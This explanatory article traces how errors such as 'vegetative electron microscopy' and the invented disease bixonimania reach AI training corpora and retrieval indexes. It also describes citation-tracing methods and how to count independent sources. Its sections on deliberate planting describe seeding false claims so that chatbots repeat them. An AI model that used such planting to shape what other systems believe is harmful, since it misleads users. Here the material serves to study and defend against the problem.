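# How trusted sources spread errors into AI training data and retrieval indexes

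## How repetition by trusted sources gives a false claim authority

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase that has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, and several large language models produce it when given the right opening words. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy. The phrase is a minor example of an error spread by trusted sources, such as journals, encyclopedias, newspapers and government bodies, which readers and software treat as reliable by default. When one of these sources repeats a false claim, the repetition looks like confirmation. Language models are trained on text containing such claims, and they retrieve the claims again in the documents they search when answering questions.

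A republication is any later text that repeats a claim, whether by copying, citing, paraphrasing or translating it. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and which texts it passed through. Republications are usually easy to find. Provenance is usually harder to establish, but several people have tried to reconstruct it for this phrase.

### A phrase with two possible origins

A Russian chemist who posts under the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper about breaking down ibuprofen in wastewater. The chemist flagged it that November on PubPeer, a forum for comments on published research. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025), the chemist also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers, and Magazinov found more examples through Google Scholar.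 Most had authors from Iran. The count had reached 22 by April 2025.

Magazinov guessed that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" on the left is directly across from "electron microscopy" on the right. Software that reads across both columns joins them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the misreading to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also described a translation error as a second possible origin, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Papers from Iran used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019.

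The translation slip looks like the better explanation for the papers. A commenter on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Hat, pointed out that many of the papers print the abbreviation "SEM" beside the phrase. SEM stands for scanning electron microscopy, so the writers presumably meant that ordinary technique. A comment thread is weak evidence, but anyone can check this on Google Scholar. Another commenter suggested that the two errors might have combined when a translator doubted the odd phrase, searched for it, found the badly scanned page and let the phrase stand. Nobody has shown that this happened.

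In February 2024, the Elsevier journal *Industrial Crops and Products* published a paper on uses for agricultural waste that included the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a sentence about bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. Elsevier defended the phrase, telling Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief regarded it as "a way of conveying 'electron microscopy of vegetative structures'" and was content with it. But bacterial cellulose is not a vegetative structure, as Magazinov pointed out, and readers at Language Hat found that the sentence summarised a 2011 study that had used scanning electron microscopy. The journal had printed an error, and its editor then supplied a meaning for it. Elsevier eventually issued a correction. MDPI had already changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in one of its papers, and Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024,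 citing a compromised peer review among other concerns.

Snoswell and colleagues also tested whether language models had absorbed the phrase by giving them snippets of the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently continued with "vegetative electron microscopy", as did the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one run on a GPT-3.5 model, the 17 most likely continuations all gave the phrase, at 2.2 times the probability of the next alternative.

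It is therefore well established that some models learned the phrase, but how they learned it is an inference. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the training data of different models and named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as the "most likely vector". They could do this only because OpenAI had listed Common Crawl among GPT-3's sources, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. The timing is also less certain than Witzenberger suggested in telling Freethink that the phrase starts with GPT-3, "so we know kind of when this must have happened". GPT-2 could have trained on the phrase and failed to retain it, since larger models memorise more of their training text and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

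The claim that language models put the phrase into the papers is the most appealing part of this account but the least certain. GPT-3 cannot have written anything published in 2017 or 2019. It may have introduced the phrase into later papers, since the phrase became more common in the 2020s, but authors copying from one another would produce the same increase.

### From error to apparent agreement

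Far more plausible claims spread the same way. A trusted source repeats an error, and that source or a later one omits the error's origin or the doubt about it. Later texts cite the repetition instead of the first source, which is the earliest text from which the known repetitions descend. Finally, software treats the accumulated citations as support for the claim.

Coverage of the phrase's origin shows how doubt is lost as a claim is repeated. Retraction Watch wrote that Magazinov "speculated" about the 1959 page. Snoswell and colleagues wrote that the phrase "appears to have originated" in a coincidence of errors, but a few lines later stated the column misreading as fact. ZME Science described a term "born from a mix of optical scanning errors and AI training quirks". This is not unusual, because people who summarise tend to cut hedges first to save space.

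Models may cite less critically than people do. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps, using the neighbouring sentences and a few details about the paper. A separate model then classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it. Where the human author had written a contrasting citation, the models wrote a supporting one in 12.5 to 31.1 percent of cases. The reverse happened in 3.6 to 7.6 percent.

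The models never saw the sentences they were replacing, so the experiment measured what they write by default where a person had objected to something, not whether they would delete existing criticism. Part of the asymmetry arises because five of the six models wrote more supporting citations than people did overall. The models also picked works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works people chose. As a result, a famous paper that contains a false claim gets cited more often and with fewer objections.

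*GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, cites an earlier estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that human authors copy a substantial fraction of their citations from secondary sources without consulting the original work. Citations can also become circular, a process known as citogenesis, when Wikipedia supports a claim by citing a publication that took it from Wikipedia.

Repetition gives a false claim authority when readers and software count copies as independent sources. A source is independent only if it established the claim by its own observation or check, so a thousand papers that only cite one experiment still amount to one independent source. Early-career geoscientists wrote in an open letter, *The Human Guarantee* (2026), that "citation does not constitute replication", and that repeated citation can make an early error harder to identify and correct. *Dead Science Walking*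 (2026), a paper on automated research systems, also warns against mistaking citation counts for independent replication. It describes a newer way this can happen, in which one AI system cites another's claim as prior evidence and the repeated claim then looks like confirmation.

### Honest error, fraud and planting

A scanner misreading columns and a translator missing a dot are honest errors, but the spread of "vegetative electron microscopy" looks less innocent. Nicholas Wise, a research-fraud investigator at the University of Cambridge, matched the wastewater paper to a Farsi advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship for sale. People who investigate such papers treat odd phrases as signs of paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers and sell places on the author list. One automated tool, the Problematic Paper Screener, now includes "vegetative electron microscopy" among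 the phrases it looks for in 130 million articles every week. The phrase doesn't prove that a paper came from a mill, though, because an honest author with a bad translation program would produce it too.

Deliberate planting differs from both because whoever plants a claim wants machines or people to pick it up. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, did this openly as a demonstration by inventing bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review) about it in early 2024. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated outright that it was made up.

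By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the citation made the condition rank even higher with the models. That is plausible, but she gave no before-and-after measurements.

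What a correction can achieve depends on what caused the error. An honest author will often fix a mistake once someone points it out, but a paper mill has no reason to, and its other papers deserve suspicion too. Someone planting a claim studies what the software ranks highly and supplies it. Osmanovic Thunström, for example, invented a university because she knew that universities rank highly as sources. *The Human Guarantee* raises the possibility of organisations doing this commercially, using AI to mass-produce misleading material that supports a conclusion they have a stake in. Repetition then makes the claim look widely accepted, while each careful rebuttal takes someone's time.

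### How developers build a training corpus

A language model learns from a collection of text called a training corpus, most of which usually comes from the web. Web pages make up 76.1 percent of the 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in the mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, and about 80 percent of the mix for the much smaller *OPEN-1B* (2026).

Building a training dataset starts with a crawl, in which a program visits web pages and stores them. Many developers use crawls from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose archive goes back to 2008. Authority already affects which pages are collected, because Common Crawl gives priority to pages on domains that other sites often link to, as the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) explains. Common Crawl deliberately leaves the cleaning to whoever uses the data.

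Cleaning follows a fairly standard order. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which software first strips menus and other page furniture to leave the main text. Rules then block known malicious sites and keep only English and Chinese documents. The software next removes duplicates by giving each document a compact signature and comparing signatures to find near-identical texts. Finally, a quality filter scores documents, and the scores determine which ones enter the corpus or how often training uses them. OPEN-1B's developers kept only roughly a quarter of one web source, the documents above a set score for educational value. Such a score reflects the kind of text a document is, so a fluent, well-organised falsehood can score well.

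Removing duplicates is the only step that counters repetition, and it catches only near-identical wording. It would keep twenty-two different papers that contain the same nonsense phrase, because they count as separate documents. The step can also be incomplete, as when OPEN-1B's developers did not remove the overlap between their two main web sources.

After removing duplicates, developers weight the remaining documents and deliberately repeat some of them. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the model's exposure to "high-value" data, which in practice means showing it some documents more often than others. *K2-V2* (2025) explains that thorough removal of duplicates makes repetition "a design choice, not an accident". One signal its developers use to choose what to repeat is the number of years a document has stayed online. This is a sensible proxy for quality on average,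 but an error that nobody notices also stays online for years, and this signal gives it more weight over time.

### How a system answers from retrieved documents

Many products supplement a language model's training with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system fetches passages from a searchable store of documents, called the retrieval index, and gives them to the model with the user's question. To build the index, software splits documents into passages and records each in a searchable form, often a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the passages that match it best and ranks them, and the model writes an answer from those at the top.

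Suppose someone asks such a system what vegetative electron microscopy is. If the index holds journal articles, the search will find papers that use the phrase, because the words match exactly. A ranker that favours established publishers or high citation counts will move some of them up. The model then receives several peer-reviewed passages that all treat the technique as real, and may well produce a definition close to the one Elsevier's editor came up with. The journals' authority affects the answer at three points: when someone chooses what to index, when the ranker orders the results, and when the model treats agreement among journals as a reason for confidence.

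Leaving documents out can mislead just as badly. *Dead Science Walking* uses the example of ego depletion, the psychological idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. A large multi-laboratory study published in 2016 found little support for the effect. A system that retrieved only the earlier, positive papers could still present ego depletion as a promising line of research, and every citation in its answer would be genuine.

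Bixonimania probably also reached the chatbots through retrieval, at least at first. Osmanovic Thunström describes the route mainly as training on Common Crawl data. But the chatbots' answers appeared within months of the first posts, which is quick for a newly trained model to reach the public, and both Copilot and Gemini could search the web.

### Deleting an error from an index and from a model

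How an error reaches an AI system determines whether anyone can remove it. Each passage in a retrieval index is a separate record, so an operator who learns that a paper is false can delete its records, and the next search won't return them. Copies elsewhere in the index must also be deleted, but that is a finite task.

A trained model holds no record of what each document contributed to it. Training adjusts the model's billions of weights in many small steps. If θ stands for all the weights, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L measures how badly the model predicted the current batch of text, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. A batch containing "vegetative electron microscopy" slightly changes a great many weights, which also carry what the model learned from other text. Nobody can subtract the batch's effect afterwards, because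 each step starts from the weights the earlier ones produced, so the batch altered every step that followed. The certain remedy is to clean the corpus and train again from the beginning, which is very expensive for a large model. Further training can make a released model less likely to produce the phrase, but this suppresses the error without removing it, and the developer then has to test how well the suppression holds.

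Snoswell and colleagues note that a keyword filter could remove every document containing the phrase from the corpus, but would also remove the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense, including their own. Such a filter also works only on errors that somebody has already found. Developers train newer models partly on text that older models wrote, so an error can outlast both the page it came from and the first model that learned it.

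## Tracing a claim back to its first source

People usually find long-lived errors by tracing a claim back through the texts that repeat it. This takes more patience than expertise. In *Spinach, Iron and Popeye*, Sutton (2010) recalls expecting to check a story about spinach in about 30 minutes and being no closer to the answer after two weeks.

The procedure has six steps:

1. State the claim exactly. Write down who supposedly did what, when, and with what number, and split a compound claim into parts that could be true or false separately.
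2. Collect the repetitions and put them in date order. Record the wording, the source each text gives, and any misprints.
3. Follow each citation to the text it names.
4. Open that text and find the passage. An abstract or somebody else's summary won't do.
5. Note what changed between the two texts, such as a number, a date, a group of patients, or a "may" that became an "is".
6. Stop at a source that reports its own data or observation, or at a dead end. A dead end is a text that states the claim with neither data nor a reference, or a reference that leads nowhere.

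Misprints are worth recording because they show who copied from whom. Someone who copies a reference from another paper will copy a mistake in the title too, but would usually notice it after looking up the article. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, an online essay about academic legends, collects several studies that used this method. In one, Broadus looked at 148 papers that cited both a well-known sociobiology textbook and an article whose title the textbook had got wrong, and found the wrong title in 23 percent of them. Simkin and Roychowdhury found that almost 80 percent of misprints were repeats, and guessed that as many as 80 percent of citing authors had not read the original.

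That guess is probably too high. A repeated misprint proves that an author copied the reference, but the author may also have read the paper. The method is also becoming less useful, because reference software now fills in the details automatically and leaves fewer misprints to trace.

### The decimal point in the spinach story

According to a popular story, a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point, which made spinach seem to contain ten times as much iron as it does, and the cartoon sailor Popeye ate it for that reason. Lecturers like to tell the story as a warning about bad data. Sutton, a criminologist at Nottingham Trent University, told it in December 2009 and went looking for a reference the next day. He broke the story into four questions. Where did the chemist publish the wrong figure? Who corrected it in the 1930s? Did Popeye's creator, Elzie Segar, choose spinach for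 its iron? Did Popeye raise American spinach consumption by 33 percent?

Checking each part of the story separately matters because the results differ. Spinach isn't poor in iron, for example. Sutton cites US government figures of 6.43 milligrams in a 180-gram serving of boiled spinach, compared with 4.42 milligrams in a 170-gram hamburger patty. The body can absorb only a fraction of the iron in spinach, but that objection is unrelated to decimal points.

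Sutton had taken his version from a BBC web page that gave no references. A Guardian article linked to Sound Medicine, a site run by Indiana University, which gave none either. The oldest text that anyone cited was "Fake", a light-hearted article by the haematologist Terence Hamblin in the 1981 Christmas issue of the *British Medical Journal*. It has 13 references, but none for the decimal error. Hamblin told Sutton by email that he couldn't remember his source but was sure he hadn't made the story up. He later thought he had read it in *Reader's Digest*. According to *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, the magazine printed the story eight years after Hamblin did.

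Ole Bjørn Rekdal also traced the claim to Hamblin in "Academic urban legends" (2014), but from a different starting point. He began with a 1995 article in the *Journal of Internal Medicine* about the spread of false data through inadequate citation, in which K. Sune Larsson blamed "a malpositioned decimal point" and cited Hamblin. Rekdal read Hamblin's article and found that Larsson had made several errors in reproducing it, and that Hamblin had documented nothing. Rekdal goes through the steps again in *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016).

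In date order, the versions gain detail without gaining evidence:

| Year | Text | Version of the story | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Hamblin, *British Medical Journal* | Chemists overestimated the iron in the 1890s; German chemists found the decimal error in the 1930s | None |
| 1995 | Larsson, *Journal of Internal Medicine* | The myth dates from the 1930s | Hamblin |
| 2004 | Sound Medicine, Indiana University | The error was in a German study of 1870; the correction came in 1937 | None |
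| 2006 | BBC web page | The 1870 figures came from a "Dr E von Wolf" | None |
| 2009 | Coultate, chemistry book | Either "von Wolf" misplaced the point, or readers took Gustav von Bunge's figure for dried spinach as fresh | None |

The chemist's name was Emil von Wolff, so the shared misspelling suggests that the later writers copied from one another or from a common source. Anyone who only counted these texts would see agreement. A writer for McGill University recalled seeing no need to look further into the story, partly because Hamblin's article seemed to confirm it. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, described the debunking as just as full of mistakes as the belief it was supposed to correct.

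Sutton settled the question about Segar. In a newspaper strip of 3 July 1932, Popeye explains that he eats spinach for its vitamin A, and Sutton found no mention of iron in the hundreds of strips he read. But he also concluded that Hamblin had invented the decimal error story, when he had shown only that he couldn't find an earlier version. There was one. Sutton's *The Spinach, Popeye, Iron, Decimal Error Myth is Finally Busted* attributes the story to the nutritionist Arnold Bender, who told it in the 1970s.

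Mielewczik and Moll (2016), in *Spinach in Blunderland*, searched German and French sources that Sutton had missed. The earliest iron measurement they found dates from 1846. In 1892 Bunge, a physiologist in Basel, wrote that one of the spinach figures in Wolff's compilation was 16 times too high. This was some forty years before the German correction in Hamblin's version, but Bunge didn't say that a decimal point had caused the error. His own lower figure still put spinach above egg yolk in iron content, and he helped spread the belief that spinach was rich in iron by presenting that figure in a lecture in 1895. *Nature* printed a short notice, and by 1910 more than 200 newspapers had repeated the claim.

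The origin of the decimal point story is still uncertain. A 1960 report included the tenfold overestimate but blamed textbooks for presenting the figure for dried leaves as the figure for fresh ones. Mielewczik and Moll think the most likely origin is a 1934 German pharmacology textbook, which listed published values for spinach that differed more than tenfold. The online post *The wrong old narrative* proposes that the story came from a real decimal error in a 1939 *Science* article. The article was about dried peas and beans, and Bender may have confused them with spinach when he recalled it decades later.

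The textbook would explain why Hamblin credited German chemists of the 1930s, while the *Science* article contains a decimal error. Neither proposal includes a citation linking it to Bender, so for now the claim can be traced back only as far as him.

### How citations distort real data

A chain of citations can also lead back to real data but distort them along the way. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced such distortions for the claim that muscle fibres in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce the protein beta amyloid, which then injures them. He searched PubMed for English-language papers that addressed the claim, up to October 2007, and found 242, linked by 675 citations. He then separated the papers that reported their own data from reviews, animal and cell experiments, and the rest.

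Only ten papers central to the dispute had their own data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or refuted it. Three came from independent laboratories that together examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients, and in the other seven they found five at most, in biopsy sections that typically contain thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten.

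Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic ignoring of papers that conflict with a claim. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones, so loyalty to a famous laboratory doesn't explain the bias. The laboratory's researchers never cited one of those two again, although they cited other primary data on the protein 104 times.

A second distortion, amplification, happens when authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, usually reviews. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of papers that each cite the next. If a review cites four data papers and 50 later papers cite the review, this creates 50 × 4 = 200 two-step paths without adding any data. In general, if *A* is a matrix with a 1 wherever one paper cites another and a 0 elsewhere, the entries of *Aᵏ* count the paths *k* steps long, so each new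 layer of reviews multiplies the total.

Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations in Greenberg's network grew sevenfold, while supportive citation paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Four reviews by one research group carried 95 percent of all paths, so they are the obvious place to start for anyone who wants to know why the field believes this claim.

Greenberg groups the remaining distortions under the name invention, and they are the ones to look for at step five:

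- Citation diversion changes the meaning of the cited work. One paper had found no beta amyloid or its precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim, and within ten years those three citations had produced 7,848 supportive paths.
- Citation transmutation turns a hypothesis into a fact. A paper proposed that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it for the statement that the deposits come before other damage.
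- A dead end citation leads to a paper that doesn't address the claim at all. Of 37 citations for the idea that amyloid accumulates early, nine were dead ends.
- Back door invention presents short conference abstracts as if they were full, peer-reviewed papers.
- Title invention announces an experimental result in a title when the paper reports no such experiment.

To test the effect of these omissions, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors acknowledged the critical findings available at the time whenever they made a supportive statement. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities by the same mathematical measure he had used to rank the popular ones. The apparent consensus therefore depended on what authors left out, though this doesn't show that the claim is false, since Greenberg ran no experiments on muscle. He studied only one claim, and sorting statements into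 supportive and critical takes judgement. A colleague checked the extraction of text and citations for 17 percent of the papers, including all those with primary data.

The best-known case of a claim that lost its context began in 1980, when Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, of Boston University Medical Center, published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reporting that addiction was rare among hospital inpatients who had received narcotics. In 2017 the same journal published an analysis by Canadian researchers of the 608 citations the letter had received by that March. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72 percent (439, as Inverse reported) used the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and 81 percent (491, as The Washington Times reported in 2017) didn't mention that the patients were in hospital.

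The missing words matter because doctors were using the letter to judge the risk for people who would take opioids at home for months or years. CBS News quoted one citing text that described a group of pain patients as "literally at no risk for addiction". Inverse's article on the Canadian analysis repeated the misreading that the researchers had documented, describing the letter as being about patients with chronic pain.

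WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports that the researchers believed this pattern of citation contributed to the opioid crisis by easing prescribers' fears. In it, Jick regrets how people used the letter. Citations more than doubled in 1996, as the painkiller OxyContin was coming into use, which fits the researchers' explanation. But the timing also suggests that the new drug created a demand for reassuring references, and a count of citations can't separate the two effects. The letter reported an observation about hospital patients, so tracing this claim leads to a real source that never supported the broader statement.

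The journal has since attached an editor's note to the letter, but exposing a myth often changes little. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited three papers written to expose academic myths. Of these articles, 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and 40 took a critical view. Someone tracing a claim therefore has to read how later authors use a debunking, since even a widely cited one may be cited mostly by people who still believe the myth.

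### Loops through Wikipedia

Citogenesis is harder to detect than an ordinary citation chain because a reader who checks the reference for a Wikipedia statement will find the statement there.

Proving that a citation is circular takes three documents with dates:

1. A version of the Wikipedia article that contains the claim without a citation.
2. A later publication that repeats the claim and took it from Wikipedia.
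3. A still later version of the article that cites the publication.

The first and third are usually easy to check because Wikipedia keeps dated copies of an article's past versions. Most suspicions fail on the second, because the order of dates doesn't rule out that the publication found the claim somewhere other than Wikipedia. Identical wording, a shared mistake, or an admission by the writer helps. The strongest evidence is that somebody invented the claim on Wikipedia, since the publication then had nowhere else to get it.

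The case of Jar'Edo Wens, a supposed Aboriginal Australian god, nearly meets the test. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) reports that his Wikipedia article was exposed as a hoax in March 2015, by which time at least one nonfiction book had listed him as a real god. The article is the first document, because an invented god has no genuine source, and the book is the second. The third would be a version of the article that cited the book, but the paper describes no such version. The incident therefore shows that a falsehood spread from Wikipedia into print, but not that the article later cited the book as a source.

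The spinach story has the opposite gap. Its third document is Wikipedia's entry on Popeye, which repeated the tale of "Dr. E von Wolf" and his misprint when Sutton checked it. The entry's only reference was the BBC page, which cited no source. The loop would be complete if the entry's history included an uncited version from before the BBC page and the BBC's writer had used it. Otherwise the error may have spread from the BBC to Wikipedia.

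How often such loops can form depends partly on how long false statements stay up. Kumar and colleagues studied 21,218 hoax articles that Wikipedia editors had flagged and deleted. Editors flagged 90 percent within an hour of the article's first routine review (known as patrolling), 92 percent within a day and 96 percent within a month. About one in a hundred lasted more than a year after that review.

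A hoax that survives its first day is much more likely to last, with a 50 percent chance of remaining for at least another month and an 18 percent chance of remaining for another year. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, held Wikipedia's official "good article" status for about five years before editors exposed it in 2012. Most hoaxes attract few readers, but 24 of those in the study had more than 10,000 views each.

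These figures probably understate the problem for anyone tracing a claim. They include only hoaxes that somebody caught, so the survival times exclude any hoax still undetected in 2016. They also cover only whole articles. Citogenesis usually needs just one false sentence in an article about something real, and Kumar and colleagues left such sentences out because Wikipedia has no way of tagging a single false fact.

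Later research has mostly asked other questions. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) uses traffic to related articles to study when people are more likely to create hoaxes. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) compares 311 hoax articles with genuine ones on similar subjects and finds that their styles are very similar, with medians of 9.5 and 9.4 on one stylistic measure. This helps explain why reading the article alone, even carefully, is a poor way to detect a hoax. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who saw a hoax beside a genuine article, and couldn't search the web, picked out the hoax only 66 percent of the time. A program was right on 86 percent of the same pairs, partly because it also used the creator's editing history and the number of other articles that mentioned the subject.

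*Hoaxpedia* also shows why someone who suspects a loop should save copies early. Deleting a hoax protects future readers, but it can also remove the first of the three documents. Editors had deleted some of the 311 hoaxes, so the paper's analysis of editing histories could include only 164.

### How often a citation fails to support its sentence

Most breaks in a citation chain are more ordinary than a hoax. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking and reporting inaccurate citations, describes a study in which Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology papers. In 7.2 percent, the cited article did not support the statement at all. In another 11.1 percent, the article allowed other interpretations, sometimes including the opposite one.

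Citation errors may be more common in medicine. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* cites earlier research that found a 25 percent error rate in medical journals, and half of those errors were major. The paper's own count shows how much the rate depends on what counts as an error. Of the citations to 19 papers from one laboratory, 12.3 percent were inaccurate, but most of these were secondary citation errors, where an author credits a paper with something it took from another source. Only 2.3 percent of the citations were outright miscitations.

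The error rate also varies widely between papers. It was 70 percent for another paper from the same laboratory, on folic acid in food and birth defects, and several of the articles citing that paper reported the opposite of what it had found. An average for a whole field is therefore a poor guide to a particular claim, and a paper on a disputed subject deserves more checking than the average alone would justify.

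Modest error rates compound along a chain of citations. If each citation has a probability *q* of failing to support its sentence, and the failures are independent, the chance that all *n* citations in a chain are sound is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a chain of four, that chance is 74 percent with the ecology figure of 7.2 percent, and 59 percent with 12.5 percent, the rate of major errors implied by the medical figure. Real failures aren't independent, because people copy a striking misreading more often than a dull accurate statement, so the long chains behind popular claims may fail more often than this.

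### Signs that a trace has failed

The clearest sign of failure is that the earliest text states a figure without giving any basis for it. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and offered no evidence. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles and 37 times in popular media. Other works had cited the academic articles a total of 4,125 times. Some texts had changed the number or its context, and some citation chains never named a source.

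Sometimes the source exists but hardly anyone can have read it. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis* gives the example of the American psychologist David McClelland, who published several books through his own consulting company. The books have hundreds of citations, but the essay reports finding no copies online, in library catalogues or from second-hand booksellers. When many people cite a text that nobody seems able to obtain, they have probably copied the reference.

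Other claims can be traced only to people's memories. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* examines a famous remark, attributed to a former US Surgeon General, that medicine had beaten infectious disease. It traces the remark to second-hand spoken accounts, given more than two decades later, of a speech for which nobody had identified a transcript. A publication then gave the remark an incorrect citation, which later authors relied on.

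A claim can be true even if a trace finds no source for it. The lichen estimate could be roughly right by luck, or rest on observations that its author never published. The trace supports only the statement "no source found", together with a list of the databases and languages searched. The list shows readers where they could still look. Sutton's first search, for example, missed both Bender and much of the German literature.

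In Greenberg's study, algorithms alone could identify the authoritative papers and measure amplification, but a person had to read closely to find which papers contained data and which citations misrepresented the papers they cited. Language models can now do much of that reading. Given a sentence and the full text of the paper it cites, a model can look for a supporting passage and point out where the sentence goes beyond it. It can also sort citations by attitude, as the classifier did in Liu and colleagues' experiment on AI-written citations.

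A tool that checks one citation at a time would still accept much of the spinach story. Larsson wrote that a misplaced decimal point had caused a tenfold overestimate, and Hamblin's article does say that, so the citation looks sound apart from the dates. The tool would find the real problem only if it also checked Hamblin's source, because the sentence in Hamblin's article has no reference. The tool would also approve every accurate citation of a review, however little data supported the review. And it couldn't detect a citation that an author had left out, which is how the six critical papers on myositis came to be overlooked. To catch such omissions, it would have to search for contrary evidence itself, including in old or foreign-language publications that may exist only as poor scans.

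## Counting how many independent sources support a claim

Someone who has traced a claim knows which texts copied which, but still has to decide how strongly the texts support it as a group. That depends on how many of them are independent.

### Why a copy adds nothing

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

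LR = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Multiplying the odds on a claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a newspaper would print a certain claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The ratio for its report is then 4 to 1. If three such newspapers investigate separately and all print the claim, even odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5 percent.

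Now suppose the second and third newspapers reprint whatever the first one prints. Once the first report is out, the reprints will appear whether the claim is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds that the claim is true are 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A reader who mistakes the reprints for independent investigations would put the chance of error at 1.5 percent, when it is actually 20 percent.

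Good sources agree whenever they are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are dependent. The multiplication is valid only if, once we know whether a claim is true, one source's report doesn't help predict what another will print.

Copying is routine in news. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines among the falsehoods that spread across several sources. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9 percent of them. The true share is higher because the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection, so it missed many matching articles. Of the 150 matched pairs they sorted by cause, 52 were news agency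 stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated material, 8 were press releases and 1 was an article republished from another outlet. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

### The effective number of sources

Many sources are neither fully independent nor pure copies. Two reporters may work separately but phone the same expert. The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources that would be as informative as *n* partly dependent ones:

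*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of two sources. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Ten sources with ρ = 0.9 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent sources. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. Even with ρ at 0.2, a thousand sources count as slightly fewer than five.

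The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each of *n* estimates has an error variance of σ², their average has a variance of σ²/*n* when the errors are independent and σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* when each pair of errors has correlation ρ. Setting the second variance equal to σ²/*m* and solving for *m* gives the effective number. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed this kind of problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, mainly for normally distributed errors. They found that the value of adding another dependent source can fall very rapidly.

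The formula assumes that all sources are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation and that each source gets equal weight. When correlations differ, people usually plug in the average, which can mislead. For example, if nine of ten texts are versions of one report and the tenth is independent, 36 of the 45 possible pairs have a correlation of 1 and nine have a correlation of 0. The average is 0.8 and the formula gives 1.2, although there are two independent sources. The figure of 1.2 is right if all ten texts are weighted equally, because the copied report then gets nine-tenths of the weight. Someone who knows where the texts came from can do better by keeping one version of the copied report and dropping the other eight.

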